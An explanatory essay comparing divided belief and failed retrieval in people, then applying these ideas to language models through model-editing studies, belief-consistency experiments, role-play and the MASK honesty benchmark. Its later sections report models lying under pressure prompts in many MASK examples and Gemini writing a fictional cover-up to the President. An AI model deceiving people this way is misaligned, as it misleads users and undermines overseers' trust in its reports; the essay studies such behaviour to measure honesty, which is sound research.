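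In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read 13 reports about a warehouse fire. The fifth report said that oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started, and the sixth withdrew this. Ten minutes later, 90% of those who had seen the correction still mentioned these materials when answering questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Yet more than 90% recalled the correction when asked about it directly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people believed both the original report and the correction, and that the question determined which one they used. This conclusion assumes that anyone who relies on a statement in an inference believes it.

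They also appeal to context-sensitive memory. They propose that each fragment has a heading, usually the place where the person learned its contents, and that a search goes through the headings first. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café should then recall its meaning faster after a reminder of the café. They cite encoding specificity and context-dependent memory as examples of this effect. They also cite experiments in which people were more likely to forget an object they were carrying after walking through a doorway, even when the distance and time were the same.

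The memory findings support separate stores less than Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest. Thomson and Tulving's experiments, which they cite, varied the words beside the target, not the place, and the effect of place on recall now looks small. A single store would also produce these findings if each record included details of the surroundings, because the place would then be one more cue. The dog may also have kept both lessons in one memory and used the room to select between them. In the fire experiment, a question about the cause could have led people to recall the paint but not the correction. They would then have failed to retrieve something they knew, rather than believed two contradictory things.

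The same problem affects Bendaña and Mandelbaum's argument from repeated guesses. In a 2008 experiment, people estimated quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports in the United States, then estimated them again. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess, and the improvement was larger when the second guess came three weeks later than when it came immediately. Bendaña and Mandelbaum attribute this to the guesses drawing on different fragments with independent errors. But if people searched one store twice and happened to find different facts, their errors would also be partly independent.

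In a footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum say it makes no important difference whether a mind has two databases and can open only one at a time, or has one database and can reach only half of its contents. They then ask what evidence could show that limited access comes from a bad search rather than poorly organised information, but they leave the question for another paper, partly because they have "absolutely no idea of how to go about addressing it". If the difference is as hard to detect as they suggest, evidence about which memories people can reach cannot establish separate stores. That would take other evidence, such as contradictory beliefs that persist or corrections that fail to spread.

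### Limited access without division

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, published in *Manuscrito*, argues that even limited access to information can be explained without dividing a system's beliefs. A system may be unable to use information it has because of how it processes its representations. The paper starts from a machine described by Stalnaker that takes two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together they carry information about whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does depends on that information.

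A third component, C, compares the signals from A and B. If they match, the sum is even, and if they differ, it is odd. The machine can give one response to even sums and another to odd ones. It still can't respond to whether the first number is even, because C gives the same output for two even numbers as for two odd ones. Component A registers the first number correctly every time, but that information never guides the machine's behaviour. According to the paper, this can't be fragmentation, because a fragment has to guide behaviour in at least some situation.

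The paper defines a system as having access to information *i* in condition *c*, for the purpose of behaviour *b*, if it is disposed in *c* to make *b* depend on *i*, so that it would do *b* if *i* held and would not do it otherwise. This definition is close to Elga and Rayo's, which also ties access to a situation and a purpose. But unlike theirs, it doesn't require everything a person can access in one situation to obey the laws of probability, and two objections to fragmentation target that requirement.

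Soysal made the first objection in 2022. A chess player trying to win has the rules and the positions of the pieces in mind for a single task. These determine which moves will win, yet the player may have no idea which moves those are. A defender of fragmentation could say that the player's knowledge must be spread over several fragments, but Soysal considers it ad hoc to say this every time someone misses a consequence of what they know.

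Bjerring and Tang turn a similar point into a proof. Suppose that a person knows some premises and the rules of inference in one fragment. Each step of a proof is then true in all the possible worlds of that fragment, and so is the conclusion, however long the proof. The person may be ignorant across fragments but is logically perfect within each one. Access tables have the same difficulty. Let s₁ obviously entail s₂, and s₂ obviously entail s₃. In a situation where the person can see both steps, the probability function P must satisfy:

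P(s₁) ≤ P(s₂) and P(s₂) ≤ P(s₃), so P(s₁) ≤ P(s₃)

The function therefore respects the entailment from s₁ to s₃, even if the person can't see it. Elga and Rayo had used the same chain of inequalities to argue that a single function can't describe a person who sees only obvious steps. They instead require each function to respect obvious entailments only among the sentences the person has in mind in that situation. They could reply to Bjerring and Tang that nobody has every step of a long proof in mind at once. This reply helps more with long proofs than with chess, where a player can keep all the rules in mind and still miss a win.

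The Manuscrito paper describes a machine that behaves more like a person. It receives two formulas and has a limited time to turn the first into the second by a fixed rule. If it succeeds, it reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it stops. It may get from s₁ to s₂ and from s₂ to s₃ but run out of time between s₁ and s₃, though it would succeed with more time. This explanation does not refer to separate beliefs.

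The paper applies this to Lewis as well. If one fragment contained the beliefs that Nassau Street ran east–west and that the railway was parallel to it, then it also implied that the railway did not run north–south, and Lewis should sometimes have acted on that implication. But he might never have drawn it, and might always have gone north or south to see more of the track. In that case, he held the three beliefs without having worked out that they conflicted, and no fragment contained the belief that the railway ran east–west.

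This is a good reason to doubt that Lewis's case must involve fragments with perfect logic inside them. It is weaker evidence against fragments in general, since Bendaña and Mandelbaum's stores need not contain everything that follows from their contents. Stalnaker himself accepted that some limits on access come from computation. The paper also describes how simple invented machines work, and leaves the processing in actual minds to later research. Still, its general idea fits many retrieval failures, in which a search may stop before it reaches the answer. For example, repeating "Let me think." helped Gemini answer factual questions, apparently through more processing without any new information.

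### Four tests

Observing what a person can and can't recall in one situation doesn't distinguish divided belief from failed retrieval, but other observations could. The table uses "divided belief" in the narrower sense, in which two fragments contradict each other.

| Test | Retrieval failure | Divided belief | Learning failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What replaces the right answer? | A gap or a changeable guess | The same contrary answer each time | A gap or a changeable guess |
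| Does a neutral cue restore the fact? | Yes, if it reaches the record | Yes, if it activates the other fragment | No |
| What happens when both contents come up together? | The fact fills the gap or replaces the guess | The two conflict until the person revises one | No stored fact is there to come up |
| Does new information spread to other settings? | Yes, wherever a cue can reach it | Not reliably, and the old answer may persist | Not to forms of the question the person never learned |

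A stable contrary answer is the clearest sign of divided belief, but a strong competing memory could also produce the same answer every time. A belief should guide more than one kind of behaviour. If Lewis believed, while he was on Nassau Street, that it ran east–west, he should have pointed across it for north and expected the evening sun at one end of it. Someone who had only picked up the habit of saying "east–west" might do neither. A test should use consequences that are easy to work out, since people miss difficult consequences even of beliefs they firmly hold.

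A neutral cue neither contains the answer nor gives facts from which someone could infer it. The question "Is 'dreamt' a word of English ending in MT?" isn't neutral, and neither is any question to Jack that mentions Beatrice Ogden. The corridor outside 23-H might be. If seeing it brings back her name, Jack had learned the name in a form he could use, which rules out learning failure. This doesn't distinguish retrieval failure from divided belief, because the corridor could be a better cue to the same record or could activate a different fragment of his beliefs. His earlier answers are more informative. If he had been saying "I don't know", the name fills a gap, but if he had been confidently naming Carol Hughes, he may have held two conflicting beliefs. If no cue works, learning failure becomes more likely, although a better cue may exist.

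Activating both beliefs at once tests whether a contradiction persists because the beliefs are kept separate. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose a principle called Merge, under which a person resolves contradictions between two fragments that become active together by deleting one of the conflicting beliefs or isolating it. This fits Lewis's report that his beliefs changed as soon as he combined them. They call the principle speculative and allow that two fragments might instead merge temporarily and then separate again. Asking Lewis again a month later, in both places, would help test this possibility. If he had gone back to his old map on Nassau Street, that would suggest that the fragment had survived, but it could also mean that he had failed to recall the correction there.

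The same test can separate divided belief from a limit on processing. Suppose someone had read Lewis his three beliefs one after another, and he had agreed with each and noticed nothing wrong. All three would have been active at once, so separate fragments wouldn't explain why the contradiction survived. He would have failed to work out that the beliefs conflict. More time to think should help him even if his situation stays the same, whereas someone with divided beliefs should need a change of situation or a reminder of the other belief.

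The spread of new information is the hardest test to interpret. Egan argues that updates must reach some fragments and not others, because otherwise the fragments would grow more alike and we could not explain how they had formed. Suppose Lewis learns on the train that the railway runs northeast. If he has one record of its direction, any cue that later reaches it should bring back the new direction, but if he has two, he may still use the old direction on Nassau Street.

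But encoding specificity also predicts that he will recall the correction best on the train, where he learned it. Learning failure also predicts that a correction will spread unevenly, since someone who has learned a fact in only one direction won't learn the other direction when the fact changes. A failure to answer in the second setting fits either explanation. Confidently giving the old answer fits divided belief better, provided the person can recall the correction at the time.

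The warehouse fire experiment could be adapted to check this by asking people about the correction just before asking why the fire spread so quickly. If they stopped mentioning the paint, they had probably just failed to retrieve the correction. If they still blamed the paint while remembering that there had been none, failed retrieval could not explain their answer. That result would also count against Merge, because the contradiction would have persisted with both beliefs in mind.

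An insight can spread to some settings and not others. In Elga and Rayo's model of reasoning, someone who works out that one statement follows from another updates every row of the access table. Egan objects that this is too demanding and suggests a graded standard, on which people do better the more widely an insight spreads. A researcher could apply the same standard to corrected facts by counting the settings in which a model gives the new answer and recording whether it gives the old answer or none in the rest.

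## Contradictory answers, belief and honesty

Lewis revised his beliefs about Princeton as soon as he considered them together. Researchers can create a similar conflict in a language model by changing a fact in its weights and then asking about that fact in the reverse direction.

### A fact edited from one side

Model editing changes a fact in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. It is meant to correct errors and outdated facts, but researchers usually test it by inserting false ones. *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BAKE, a benchmark of such edits. In one example, Paris becomes the capital of England. The edited model should then complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England", and answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. BAKE includes an edit only if the original model gave the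 old answer, here "London", to the reverse question.

Researchers edited a fact in Meta's LLaMA-2 7B with ROME, one of the best editing methods at the time. The model gave the new fact 99.70% of the time when asked in the direction of the edit, but only 0.26% of the time when asked in reverse. Other methods and models had the same weakness. The researchers' own method, BIRD, adjusts both ends of a fact at once and improved the reverse answers.

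The way ROME works helps explain the result. It treats part of an MLP as a table W that returns a value for each key. The key k* comes from the last token of the subject, "Paris", and ROME searches for a value v* that makes the model write "England". It then changes the table so that k* returns v*. For any key k, the edited table W′ returns:

W′k = Wk + α(k)(v* − Wk*)

The number α(k) is 1 for k* and close to 0 for keys that don't resemble it. A question about the capital of England looks up the table with the key for "England", so the table should return almost the same value as before, and the model should still answer London.

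This problem can also arise in diffusion language models, even though they fill in hidden words in any order. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They first traced how LLaDA looks up a fact. The first attention layer moves information from the words for the relation to the vector of whichever entity is visible, and the MLPs in the next eight layers use the combined vector as a key. The key therefore depends on the entity, the wording of the relation and the direction of the question, so an edit fitted to one question may not affect another about the same fact.

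Guo and colleagues then tested edits from BAKE. The table gives the percentage of reverse questions on which each model favoured the new fact. The yes/no questions had the form "Is the capital of England Paris?" For the last row, Guo and colleagues fitted the edit to several versions of the sentence, for example with some of the relation words hidden.

| Edit | LLaDA, open question | LLaDA, yes/no | Dream, open question | Dream, yes/no |
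|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 18.2 |
| Forward only | 22.5 | 38.9 | 20.1 | 32.1 |
| Both directions | 42.0 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 44.1 |
| Both directions, several versions | 63.2 | 55.6 | 83.6 | 55.8 |

A forward edit made no difference to the open reverse questions. When Guo and colleagues measured α in LLaDA, it averaged about 0.6 for paraphrases of the forward question but only 0.08 for reverse questions, so the reverse questions activated very little of the edit. After they edited the reverse direction too, α for reverse questions rose to 0.56.

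Guo and colleagues describe this as a difference between availability and reachability, but they don't use "availability" as Tulving and Pearlstone did. They call a reverse answer available if the model's design allows it to fill in the first entity, even if the weights contain nothing to fill in. In Tulving and Pearlstone's sense, the forward edit doesn't seem to have made the reverse link available.

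### Two successful retrievals

Retrieval failure alone can't explain why an edited model contradicts itself, because both cues work. "Paris" retrieves England, and "England" retrieves London. The edit never created a link from England to Paris, which is a learning failure. The model contradicts itself because the old link from England to London is still there.

The model resembles someone with a divided belief in that it gives a contrary answer and the new information doesn't change its answer to the other question.

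The yes/no questions come closest to testing both contents at once, because each question names both Paris and England. Forward edits raised agreement with the new fact by 8 percentage points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream, probably because "Paris" activated part of the edit. The models still favoured the old fact in more than 60% of cases. A better test would let a model reason before it answers, to see whether it detects the conflict.

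But a belief should guide more than one kind of behaviour, and many edits don't. Guo and colleagues edited facts that the models had got wrong, then asked ordinary questions about them in new wordings. With the best edits, only 26% of LLaDA's answers and 39% of Dream's were at least partly right. If a model completes a sentence with the new fact but usually fails to give it when asked a question, it has learned something closer to a stock phrase than a belief.

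BAKE even rewards some inconsistency. After an edit has made Paris the capital of England, a model scores well if it still says the Louvre is in France. Someone who believed the edited fact would have to explain how a museum in Paris could be in France if Paris is in England.

One-sided edits may not be inevitable. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* reports that, in models trained from scratch on artificial networks of facts, edits can carry over to the reverse fact and to other facts that depend on it. That doesn't show that ordinary pre-training would produce the same ability.

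The same tests would apply to a model that answers a question correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili. A Swahili answer that kept changing would suggest a guess, while one that stayed the same and also shaped the answers to related Swahili questions would suggest a divided belief. The subject's English name could be added to the Swahili question as a neutral cue. If the model then gave the right answer rather than guessing, it had stored the fact but the Swahili wording hadn't retrieved it.

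### One estimate on different scales

Other contradictions appear when a model has to turn an estimate into a decision. For example, a model might give an event a 60% chance but reject a bet on it at good odds. It might have two conflicting estimates, or it might have one and apply it inconsistently.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to decide whether patients needed a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

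The model got 16 prompts for each case, three for a probability estimate and 13 for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts formed four sets of three, and the prompts within a set called for the same choice. One set consisted of an instruction to act if the probability was above 33.3%, a decision in which a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that would win two points or lose one.

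Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number z for each case, between 0 and 1, that would predict all of a model's answers. They interpret z as its degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that:

log[P(act) / (1 − P(act))] = a + b × log[z / (1 − z)]

Here a and b are constants for each prompt, and b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. The model's threshold for a prompt is the value of z at which it is equally likely to act or not.

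In the most capable models, a z estimated from one kind of answer predicted the other kind well. When two cases had different outcomes, its accuracy at putting them in the right order was usually 80–95%, where chance is 50%. Using two numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. This is some evidence against divided belief in these tasks, because two independent fragments should need two numbers. But if the fragments' estimates usually rose and fell together, one number might still predict the answers well.

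The strongest models also treated equivalent prompts in much the same way. Weaker ones often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was presented as a bet. Suppose a model's estimate, z, is 0.40, and its threshold for acting is 0.33 under a plain instruction but 0.50 for the matching bet. It will act under the instruction but refuse the bet. These answers conflict even though the model is comparing the same estimate with two different thresholds. Smolin and Wilder suggest that this explains some of the weaker models' contradictions. It doesn't explain all of them, since these models' answers were also harder to predict in general.

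A model can also give different answers because its reasoning varies from run to run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities. Two runs of the same model can therefore disagree even if there are no conflicting beliefs stored in its weights.

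The prompts in all these tasks supplied the evidence, so the models were mainly judging it rather than recalling stored facts. A model could judge patients' records consistently and still give contradictory answers about facts it has to recall, such as facts about Paris.

### Playing a part

A prompt can also change a model's answer by giving it a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. It seems to have been writing fiction, in which case the character lied but the model did not.

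Failed retrieval is a poor explanation for this answer, because the prompt describes the incident and the model needed that information to write a convincing cover-up. Divided belief doesn't fit well either, because a person with divided beliefs acts sincerely on whichever belief is active, while the agent in the story knows what he is hiding.

When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to stop role-playing and describe itself after prompts like this, it almost always dropped the role. But when a prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, it was very hard to talk out of this, unlike when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues think that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed its belief about its own identity, in which case it was sincere when it falsely claimed to be Qwen.

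In other cases, a false answer may come from a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question, claims that the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a one-letter reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added an explanation. In one reply, it wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan, which a model trying to deceive him would have been unlikely to disclose.

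### Error or lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intention that someone else accept it as true. By this definition, a model that names the Stone Roses because it can't retrieve Oasis has made an error rather than lied. Hidden knowledge of the right answer doesn't make a wrong answer a lie either. When Gemma named BMW as the maker of a Volvo bus, its internal vectors favoured Volvo, but nothing suggests that it meant to mislead anyone.

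MASK separates lies from errors by establishing what a model believes before judging what it says under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, such as in a press statement. Separately, Ren and colleagues ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If the answer is yes or no, they add two indirect questions.

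Another language model identifies what each reply implies about the proposition, and a program compares the results. If the tested model's neutral answers conflict or indicate that it doesn't know, MASK records no belief and no lie. If the tested model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, MASK counts a lie. MASK scores accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the truth.

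Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 27–63% of examples. Across a larger group, models trained with more computation were more accurate but no more honest. Ren and colleagues checked MASK's labels by taking GPT-4o out of its role and asking whether its previous answer had been a lie. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

### How failed recall could mislead MASK

The consistency checks catch most random guesses. A model that guessed at random on five yes/no questions would give five matching answers only about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). But if it gave the same wrong answer 90% of the time on each question, all five would match about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

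Asking the same question three times also repeats the same cue, so a cue that fails once may fail every time and produce the same plausible error. The two indirect questions vary the cue, but MASK doesn't use them for propositions with numerical answers. The table shows how a recall failure could affect MASK's verdict.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | MASK's verdict | What may have happened |
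|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently false | True | Lie | The neutral questions failed to retrieve the fact, but a detail in the pressure prompt succeeded |
| Inconsistent | False | No belief, so no lie | The pressure prompt retrieved the fact, and the model concealed it |
| Consistently true | False | Lie | The pressure prompt failed to retrieve the fact |

Divided belief could cause similar mistakes. If the neutral question started from Paris and the pressure prompt from England, an edited model might give contradictory answers without concealing anything.

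Retrieval failures probably explain few of the lies that MASK records. In one of its six types of example, the prompt states the relevant facts, so the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights. If retrieval failures caused many of the apparent lies, this type should have produced far fewer, but Ren and colleagues found that no type stood out.

Role-play is a more serious concern. The secret service prompt comes from the group of examples that state the facts, so some apparent lies in that group may be fiction. Smith and colleagues also found that larger, newer models generally judged MASK's prompts much less realistic than real users' prompts, although asking about realism may have made the models more likely to judge prompts unrealistic.

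Researchers could check for recall failure by removing the reason to lie from a pressure prompt, keeping its factual details, and asking again. If the model told the truth, the pressure probably caused the false answer. If it repeated the false answer, the wording might have failed to retrieve the fact or changed the model's belief. Letting the model think before it answers the neutral questions would also help, since thinking recovers some facts that models can't recall directly.

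Neutral questions may be a good way to measure belief in capable models. In Smolin and Wilder's tasks, the best models' answers to a single question about probability predicted their other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. But a model maintaining a lie may also lie in reply to a neutral question. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that can take actions as well as answer questions, because what a model does may contradict what it says. If a model tells a user that a file is intact but then restores it from a backup, restoring the file is better evidence of what the model believes than another answer would be.
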